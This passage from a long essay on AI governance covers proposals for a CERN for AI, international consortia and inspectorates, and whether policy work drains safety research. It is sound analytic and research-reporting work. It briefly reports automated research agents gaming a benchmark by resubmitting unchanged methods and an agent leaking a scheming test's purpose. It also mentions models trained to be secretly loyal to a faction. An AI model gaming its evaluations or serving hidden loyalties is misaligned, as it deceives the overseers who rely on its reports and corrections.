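The money was meant to buy infrastructure comparable to the leading companies' by 2026. Microsoft alone was spending $19 billion a quarter when Juijn and colleagues made their estimate in 2024, so the money would not have put the laboratory ahead. They advise Europe against using the same methods as American companies to try to beat them. The laboratory would divide its computing power among three to ten research programmes, on subjects such as tools for reading a model's internal workings and systems whose limits engineers can prove mathematically. Private companies tend to avoid such programmes because any of them could fail.

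Juijn and colleagues think it unrealistic to take the whole sum from the existing EU budget, so they suggest joint borrowing or a pool of money from the EU, its member states and companies. They left for a later report the questions of who would appoint the leaders and how national governments would be represented.

Costs have changed since then. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the hardware for one leading computing cluster would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The European plan has €24.5 billion for all its capital spending. The projection assumes that past growth rates will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues caution that this method has significant limitations. Some of the forecasters they cite expect costs to reach hundreds of billions.

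Abecassis and colleagues want a wider partnership of "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too little scale to keep up alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive rights to the resulting models. A country that stayed out would have to either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind without them.

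That gives countries a reason to join, but it doesn't limit what frontier companies can do. The partnership would even buy most of its chips from American firms. It would influence OpenAI or Google indirectly, through its weight in international negotiations and its appeal to researchers who want a more responsible employer.

Europe passed its AI Act before it had anything like a CERN for AI. Supporters of such a laboratory mostly want to close a gap in industry, and some also doubt that the EU is serious about building one. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of attaching CERN's name to initiatives that fall far short of it, and calls on a coalition of willing countries to build a real CERN for AI.

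Intelsat combined public ownership with a commercial motive. As Bostrom describes it, member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the satellites, while a second chamber gave each country one vote. The United States dominated at first, but the other members gained power over time. Although membership was attractive, the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival system, Intersputnik. Intelsat began under government leadership and later became a private company.

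A design can borrow from more than one of these models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki propose that the institution pay dividends to shareholders, much as Intelsat did. Bostrom thinks some countries would prefer a consortium to shares in an American company, partly because a venture between governments looks more legitimate and because the United States could not tax their share of the profits.

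### Private companies with shareholders everywhere

Open global investment starts with industry. Bostrom considers the present arrangement a rough version of it. He wants to build on property law because it is older and better tested than anything a government might invent for AGI. In the one-company version, foreign governments and citizens could buy into a single American corporation, perhaps with any one country's share capped at 20 per cent. A rival power that shared in the profits would have somewhat less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects under present conditions.

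Bostrom also argues that shares would spread ownership more fairly than nationalization. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they controlled a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

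But shareholders may have little control over the company. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share carries 1,000. If 1 per cent of shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would hold about 91 per cent of the votes. He stresses that his numbers are only examples. A real company could spread its votes more widely, though current founders would have to agree.

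The host government would still make the safety rules. It could block a product, or stop development until the company met a standard. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up if AI improved very fast, and compares relying on it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials who work inside the company, or a full public-private partnership. So although this design begins with private companies, the government may end up closely involved in running them.

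Bostrom also wants to make it hard for the government to seize the company. The company could keep data centres abroad, or give several countries cryptographic keys so that the data centres shut down if too few of those countries renew their permission. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a financial reason to oppose nationalization, but they would have much the same reason to oppose a long safety pause. A law can forbid confiscation and still allow safety regulation, but investors who defend the ban on confiscation may lobby against the regulation.

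### Rivals that stay rivals

The White House accord and OpenAI's proposed capability limits would leave every company independent. With shared standards of this kind, industry acts before regulators do. They need the least preparation but do the least to constrain a company that refuses to take part.

This problem came up at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause on bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if every other major AI company was willing. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close. But Chang had asked him to assume the hard part, which is getting everyone else to agree. Hassabis could be sincere and still never have to pause,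 because a single unwilling rival would mean the condition wasn't met.

Governments could try to supply the missing condition by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the halt that MIRI wants, which would keep existing, safe applications available. Few if any plans are more purely regulation-first, since the limits come before there is any project to join.

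A middle course would keep the companies separate but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. The research organization Forethought mentions this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Companies would own the work, as they do under voluntary standards, but the central body could refuse permission.

### One Western project or several

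Forethought considered what would change if Western governments merged their companies' AGI efforts into one. It thinks this would probably do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. The argument depends on how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. How much this helps depends on the alternative, since regulation could also moderate a race between separate companies. Competition has some safety benefits too, because companies that want to seem more responsible than their rivals may publish safety research or look for faults in each other's systems.

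A single US project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling all its computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize too and cancel the gain, and a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Forethought adds that if leaders had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

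A single project would have fewer systems to secure and would probably get more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep out weaker thieves than China, which has great resources and would try harder. The government could also require separate companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

For Forethought, the deciding issue is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would probably also be close to the president. A small group might use it to take permanent control of the country, perhaps by training models to be secretly loyal to them. The designers could add checks and balances, but the project could later abandon these policies, whereas a company can't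 simply remove the pressure to keep its customers.

This is also the main difficulty for Hastings-Woodhouse's board and auditors. They would help most if the leaders wanted to avoid an accident and needed timely warnings, and less if the leaders themselves were the danger, because Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

Forethought's conclusion depends largely on its judgements that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent and that it is fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely, or that effective regulation won't arrive, has a stronger reason to merge the projects. The second judgement looks weaker at the end of 2026, when the American administration opposes binding limits, but that administration would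 also run the merged project. Forethought notes that a good version of either arrangement depends on the government doing its job well, and thinks the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some supporters of binding limits think a CERN for AI is a distraction, because they believe AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. They would rather have governments agree on "red lines" (things no developer may do) and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check what countries do with nuclear material.

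The critics see a problem with both forms a CERN for AI could take. Governments might well fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would give those companies no reason to slow down. Merging the leading companies and pausing everyone else would make the world safer, but the companies and their governments are very unlikely to accept it. Politicians may then put their effort into the new laboratory because it is easier to win support for. The critics also deny that an institution has to come first. For example, countries signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer before they agreed on detailed controls in the Montreal Protocol.

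The European plans fit the first half of the dilemma quite well. Their supporters argue largely from competitiveness and independence, and nothing in the plans would restrain an outside developer. It is harder to show that the laboratory would hinder a treaty, since building a data centre would not occupy the diplomats who would negotiate red lines. The laboratory and the treaty are more likely to compete for ministers' attention, and a minister who has announced a large AI laboratory may feel that he has dealt with the subject.

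Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would instead put research before regulation. In 2024 he criticized American senators for an AI roadmap that favoured regulation to support innovation over investment in research on AI's risks. A practical reason to do some of this research early is that inspectors need reliable tests before they can tell whether a developer has crossed a red line.

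In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that a body that knew where the world's largest data centres were and could inspect them would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. He bases this on the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. An article in Lawfare gives a similar warning, based on the difficulties that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors met in Iran, Syria and Russia.

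The best reply to the critics is that a laboratory and an inspectorate could each supply what the other lacks. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed building both, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. His International AI Agency would monitor computing power, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. A CERN for AI would then centralize the training of frontier models. The chip rule would restrain countries that stayed out, which a laboratory cannot do. The laboratory would give members a share in frontier research, which would make the restrictions easier to accept.

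Belfield's plan could answer the critics of a CERN for AI, but the versions that European governments are most likely to fund would not, because they have no chip rule and would leave frontier training in private hands. The plan also needs the cooperation of the United States, whose companies supply most of the advanced chips, and the inspection agreement has to come before the laboratory or at the same time. If the laboratory opens years earlier, it will be one more developer trying to reach the frontier in the meantime.

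## Does work on regulation take people, money and time from safety research?

Some critics of a CERN for AI fear that it would use up political attention that a treaty needs. The distraction claim is a similar fear about alignment research. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good outcome depends mainly on a technical solution to alignment, and that solution is what the world lacks.
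2. Policy work draws on the same people, money or goodwill as alignment research.
3. Those resources would do more good in research than in policy.
4. So early policy work lowers the chance of a good outcome.

The conclusion more or less follows from the three premises. The second premise is the easiest to check, because people have tried to count the staff and the money.

### The people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that another 500 or so did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical side doubled in three years, while the non-technical side grew fivefold and went from a quarter of the field to almost half.

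These figures suggest that policy work could have drawn anywhere from zero to 400 people away from technical research. The upper limit assumes that all of the additional non-technical staff would otherwise have gone into technical research, which would then have had 1,000 people in 2025 instead of 600.

The counts are rough estimates. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. One reader noticed that the research group Apart appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Safety staff inside AI companies are especially hard to count because many work on safety only some of the time. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from the author finding more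 organizations to include.

Safety research probably competes for technical people more with AI companies' other departments than with policy work. The post's model has technical safety staff growing by 21 per cent a year, and a commenter guessed 30 to 40 per cent for research that makes AI more capable. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

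How much policy work takes staff from safety research depends on whether the same people could do either job, and most couldn't. A lawyer who drafts licensing bills would probably not have become a machine-learning researcher, and few engineers know how to get a bill through a committee. But some skills are useful in both fields. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered "technical AI governance" as well as law and policy, and its listed skills included software engineering and information security. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, alumni of its programmes went that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

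Policy work probably takes few people from safety research, but the ones it takes may be unusually valuable, because people who understand both AI models and legislatures are rare. Some of their policy work is also safety research, such as developing better tests for dangerous capabilities, whether a company or a regulator runs the tests. The clearest case of displacement is MIRI's deliberate shift from research to policy.

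### The money

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety work done outside the AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has estimates for the main funders, as of 1 November:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
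| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | About 32 | 138 |

The total goes from roughly $570 million to $1.85 billion. Both sums are less precise than they look, because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Most funders pay for both technical and policy work, so the table can't show how much went to each.

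Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected these commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026. Policy work was expanding over the same period, so it didn't stop research funding from growing, although that funding might have grown faster without it.

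Funding work on regulation seems unlikely to take money directly from safety research, because Coefficient Giving was short of staff time, not cash. In May 2026, one of its grantmakers argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when it hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. If so, a grant to a policy group doesn't reduce the money available to a research laboratory, but assessing the policy group takes staff time away from assessing the laboratory. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, so a month spent on policy grants could delay about $2.5 million for research.

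A commenter on the post doubted this. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they weren't fully funded if money was so plentiful. The grantmaker replied that some were waiting for a review, some wanted other donors, and others would do some good with the extra money, but not enough to meet the funder's standard. The last reason means money still matters somewhat, because a research project just below the standard might get a grant if the funder had no policy work to pay for.

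### When governments pay for the research

Government attention can also bring more resources to safety research. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, started a global fund for alignment research. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million, and DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits would also be available.

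Not all of this money was new to the field. OpenAI might have spent its share on alignment anyway, and some other backers listed by Manifund, such as Schmidt Sciences, already funded safety research. The sum is also much smaller than what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. But the British fund attracted companies that might not have pooled their money without a government to organize it. Other public support is on a similar scale. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of two federal research agencies, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

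The Alignment Project is a grant programme, similar to what John McGinnis proposed in 2010, and the institute that runs it has no regulatory power. It therefore shows that ministers who worry about AI may fund research, but it doesn't show that binding rules lead to more research funding. Older hazardous industries are a better place to look for evidence of that. Someone who thinks regulation distracts from safety research could welcome the fund and still oppose a licensing law.

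Outside researchers often depend on AI companies for money and for access to the newest models, and they could lose both if campaigning for regulation led the companies to see safety researchers as opponents. The British government's fund is evidence against this worry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all joined it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for limits themselves. However, a company fighting a particular bill might be less generous towards researchers who backed it.

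### Is a technical solution what the world lacks?

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the UK institute, told DIGIT that alignment was "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". In 2026 he received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant, to start a research organization called Resolution. AI systems that do alignment research might also ease a shortage of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could speed up this research as they already speed up the development of their successors.

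*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a fairly large test. The researchers built agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying harmful requests hidden in a "jailbreak" prompt.

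Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier papers and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method and wrote it up. After a monitor checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent could then try something else, and keep going for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.60 to 0.90 closed 0.30 of the missing 0.40, or 75 per cent. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. With two benchmarks, closing 90 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other would give the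 square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50 per cent.

The agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on all ten faults, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and those chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

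For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results.

The humans had a serious handicap because they couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the best of about 150 noisy scores will tend to look better than it is. The size of the automated methods' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20 per cent, but by Anthropic's account the best automated method was only 20 per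 cent better than the best human one. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a model closer to a product. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This result covers only the ten faults in the study, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

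These results weaken the first premise where researchers already know how to measure the fault. If they can find a decent fix with a few days of cheap computing, finding fixes is less of a problem than getting every developer to apply them, and a law could help with that.

It's much less clear for faults that nobody can measure well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper co-written by Irving, warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable model. Developers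 can't release the model and wait to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to argue from indirect evidence.

Training could make the errors in this evidence harder to find, because agents learn to produce work that human reviewers approve of, and the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will also be mistakes that no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

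Evidence can mislead even when each piece is sound. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if they share a blind spot and always fail together. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are more likely to share a blind spot, and Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment could badly underestimate how likely this is.

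Chen and colleagues largely agree. They cite this argument and chose well-measured faults partly because work on them is safer to automate. A person still has to choose or build the benchmarks. The ability to tell whether a model is safe when no benchmark can settle the matter looks scarce after August 2026. That makes it more harmful to safety research for policy work to take the few senior researchers who are good at this, and less harmful for it to take people who would otherwise be testing variations on a training method.

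### What moving effort does to the odds

Even if policy takes something from research, the loss may be smaller than the number of people suggests. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* uses a deliberately crude model in which progress is proportional to the time available but only to the square root of the number of trained experts, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems take a long time however many people work on them. On this model, losing 5 per cent of the experts reduces progress by about 2.5 per cent. Even in the extreme case from the headcount, having 1,000 technical staff instead of 600 would increase progress by only about 29 per cent.

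Extra time looks very valuable under the same model. If a pause doubled the time available, and the number of experts doubled as new people finished their training, progress would rise by 2 × √2, or about 2.8 times. Without extra time, the same increase would require eight times as many experts. The post's estimate for this was $1.6 billion a year, up from at most $0.2 billion. Philanthropic funding for AI safety may now be around that level, if one adds up Manifund's estimates for 2026 without correcting for double counting. But new funding takes time to produce trained experts, and nothing suggests that the field now has eight times as many.

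A pause is also much harder to get than a grant. According to the post's guess, doubling the time might mean holding companies back by ten years, which would cost them $5 trillion, and both the United States and China would have to give up the race. Policy work could take up researchers' time for years without producing a pause.

A solution also does no good unless developers use it. If success needs both, its probability is the chance of finding a solution multiplied by the chance that developers adopt it. In an invented example, these chances are 50 and 20 per cent, so success is 10 per cent likely. Some researchers then leave for policy, which lowers the chance of a solution to 47 per cent and raises the chance of adoption to 30 per cent. Success is now about 14 per cent likely, even though alignment research has suffered.

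The move pays because research lost 6 per cent of its chance while adoption gained 50 per cent. With research down to 0.47, adoption only has to reach about 0.213 to make up for the loss. But it's easy to choose numbers that come out the other way:

| Situation | Before | After | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy work achieves little | 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.47 × 0.21 | Falls from 10% to 9.9% |
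| Policy work provokes a backlash | 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.47 × 0.15 | Falls from 10% to 7% |
| Developers would have adopted the solution anyway | 0.50 × 0.90 | 0.47 × 0.92 | Falls from 45% to 43% |
| A solution is already unlikely | 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.02 × 0.30 | Falls from 1% to 0.6% |

In the last case, research loses the same three percentage points as before, but that is now more than half of its chance of success. The third premise is therefore most plausible to someone who thinks alignment is very hard and depends on a handful of people, or that companies will adopt any good solution without a law. It is least plausible to someone who thinks research is going fairly well and that companies will ignore the results.

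The product doesn't account for a halt of the kind MIRI wants, which could prevent a catastrophe for as long as it lasted, even without a solution. The two chances may also depend on each other, because a cheap and convincing solution is easier to require by law. Nobody knows any of these numbers to within 0.03, which was the entire loss to research in the example.

### Rules that slow the wrong months

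Another version of the distraction claim is that early regulation could slow the leader too soon. A month of alignment research may be worth more when advanced AI is close, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones and use better AI to do the work. A cautious leader would want to save its lead for a long pause during that period. If early rules slow the leader but not its rivals, they use up the lead while research is still relatively unproductive.

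Suppose a careful developer is 12 months ahead of a careless one, and a month of safety research is worth one unit now and three units near the end. A rule that delays only the careful developer by six months adds six units of research now. But it also cuts the lead to six months, so the developer can pause for six fewer months near the end, which loses 18 units. The result is a net loss of 12 units. If the rule delays both developers by six months, the lead stays at 12 months and the result is a net gain of six units.

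So the objection is strongest against national rules when the nearest rival is abroad, and against voluntary restraint that only the most careful company observes. A milder version applies even to a rule that covers everyone. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* suggests that regulation may slow AI more at the beginning than near the end. Most of the extra time would then come early, when safety research is less productive, so doubling the time would less than double the useful research.

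But early rules don't have to cause an early delay. A legislature could create an agency now and let it stop training runs only after models reach some dangerous level of capability. Developers would lose little time before then, and the agency could hold back the careless developer as well as the careful one. In the example, every month of pause beyond the original 12 would add another three units. Lawmakers would have to choose the capability level in advance, which they may not be able to do, but the agency would have staff in place when a delay was most useful.

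Early alignment research needs a similar defence, and the field, like an inspectorate, needs trained people. If most progress will come near the end, research done now is worth relatively little in itself, and much of its value comes from training people who will be ready later.

The August results support the idea that research gets more productive as models improve, because agents needed only 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human ideas. But capability research may speed up even more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that its goals are usually easier to measure, so developers can quickly see whether a change has worked. In the final months before advanced AI, alignment researchers could therefore be at their most productive and still find it harder than ever to keep up. A government that waited until then to start writing a law would almost certainly be too late.

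Whether a law counts as early also depends on how soon AI can do AI research itself. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that many employees of frontier companies expected AI to fully automate AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a law passed in 2027 would probably slow development during the period when, according to the timing argument, extra time is most valuable.

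### Does alignment research distract from regulation?

Some people want to move effort the other way, from safety research to regulation. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* is a forum post addressed to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer. It also argues that outside researchers can't do as much as they would like because companies keep their newest models to themselves, and that a company in a race might not spend time and money on a safeguard even if an outsider found one.

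Safety research does overlap with capability research. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts is safer and also easier to sell. The agents that Chen and colleagues built raised safety scores by trial and error, and much the same set-up could presumably raise a score for coding or mathematics. Their code is public. But the overlap varies a great deal. Work on telling whether a model is scheming probably improves its abilities less than work on making it follow instructions. The overlap is therefore a reason to choose research projects carefully and perhaps to publish less, but not much of a reason for everyone to move into policy.

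*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* raises a more basic objection, that one safe AI doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky once proposed solving this with a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would prevent anyone from building an unsafe one, for instance by destroying the world's AI chips. According to the post, leading laboratories no longer plan for such an act and instead rely on governments to keep powerful AI away from reckless people. Rules that can do that could also keep it away from everyone. The post concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and could leave alignment to industry.

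A commenter objected that an aligned AI could help to detect and stop the others. The post's author replied that this would usually mean stopping people against their will, which only a state could do legally, so it would still need regulation. That is a good argument for having rules, but it doesn't justify neglecting alignment. Rules that let even a few people build advanced AI depend on those people knowing how to make it safe. Only a permanent, worldwide ban would remove that need, and the author admits that all the routes the post considers look difficult.

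Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) extend the complaint about present harms to research money in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to safety research. They grant that long-term research and work on accountability could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails in practice because people who multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives will always rank preventing extinction first.

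Each of these complaints needs evidence that one side's resources would otherwise have gone to the other, and the evidence is no better in this direction. A donor who funds alignment because of extinction risk would not necessarily have spent the money on complaints about biased software. Most of the lobbyists and most of the 300 technical staff the field added between 2022 and 2025 would have done poorly in each other's jobs.

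Commenters on the post addressed to effective altruists argued instead about how hard alignment is. One thought language models had been much easier to align than people expected in 2015. Someone replied that governance should come first either way, since the post had reached the same conclusion by assuming alignment was hard. The commenter accepted this but said the two views call for different policies. If alignment is very hard, governments need a way to delay AI until somebody solves it, whereas if it is easy, they can worry more about criminals and about wars fought with AI that does exactly what its owners want.

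## Can workable rules be written before the technology is understood?

People who think alignment is very hard want different laws from people who think it is fairly easy, and legislators have to choose before anyone knows who is right. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this predicament in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can steer it cheaply but doesn't know where it needs steering. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council in 1905 could have planned its suburbs around trams cheaply, but the reason to do so only became clear later, and by 1965 thousands of houses could be reached only by car.

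In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had not asked for tougher rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought a law passed then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and any serious incidents. Legislators could use that evidence to write more precise rules later.

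By June he thought it was time for precise rules. He wanted frontier models to go through technical testing, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe ones. He said governments might soon have to treat the most powerful systems more like nuclear material, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

Waiting gives regulators time to understand the technology, but it also makes the industry harder to regulate. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so many more people now lose money if a regulator delays a model. Amodei worried in June that policymakers were already at least a year behind.

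Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, an early law is acceptable even if parts of it are wrong, provided that somebody will notice the mistakes and has the power to fix them.

### How an early rule can backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 forum post by 1a3orn, argues that a misdirected rule can be worse than no rule. A company has limited safety staff and will assign them to whatever the law requires. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers, and a statute requires tests that occupy 30 of them. If the tests find nothing useful, the company does 30 per cent less real safety work on the same budget.

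This version of the distraction claim is stronger than the one about lobbying, because complying with a technical law takes time from engineers who would otherwise do alignment research.

1a3orn expected rules to target the wrong things because officials favour what they can easily see. An inspector can count chips or check that a company ran a test, but can't easily tell whether its researchers understand their model. Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to name one enforceable rule that would also make people safer was hard to meet for much the same reason.

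In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), written when licensing was a popular idea in Washington, Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford examined how licensing, audits, disclosure and registration would work in practice. They doubted that the government had enough technical expertise to run a licensing system, or that auditors had agreed-upon standards to apply. They also warned that licences could favour established companies.

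Part of that analysis is now out of date. Government institutes test frontier models, and Zvi writes that the major laboratories all test their models before release and that doing without outside testers would make as little sense as skipping their own tests. But he still asks who would audit a company's risk report and who would decide whether it was good enough. Evaluators have gained experience since 2023, but they haven't settled what counts as a pass.

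A rule can also protect bad practice. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If so, approving models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Companies already approve their own models for release, so an official review makes matters worse only if it leads someone to be less vigilant, such as a customer, a court or a legislator who would otherwise have done more.

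Whether regulation pushes AI work abroad, as some critics expect, depends on which activity the law covers. A company that trains its models in Texas must still follow a rule about selling AI in Europe unless it gives up its European customers. A rule about training or internal use is easier to avoid because it binds only developers within the government's reach. Amodei wants this second kind of rule, and Diario TI reports that he would combine it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

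The remaining worry is that a weak law uses up the political will for a better one. The disclosure laws haven't had that effect on Anthropic so far. It asked for disclosure in 2025, then for compulsory testing in June 2026 and waiting periods in November. A weak federal law would do more damage if it also cancelled stronger state laws. When Republicans proposed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei objected that this would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

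### What the first laws require

Several governments have written rules before the technology is fully understood. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

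| Law | Who it covers | What developers must do | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy; above the threshold, also test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it in the EU |
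| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days and leave whistleblowers alone | No |
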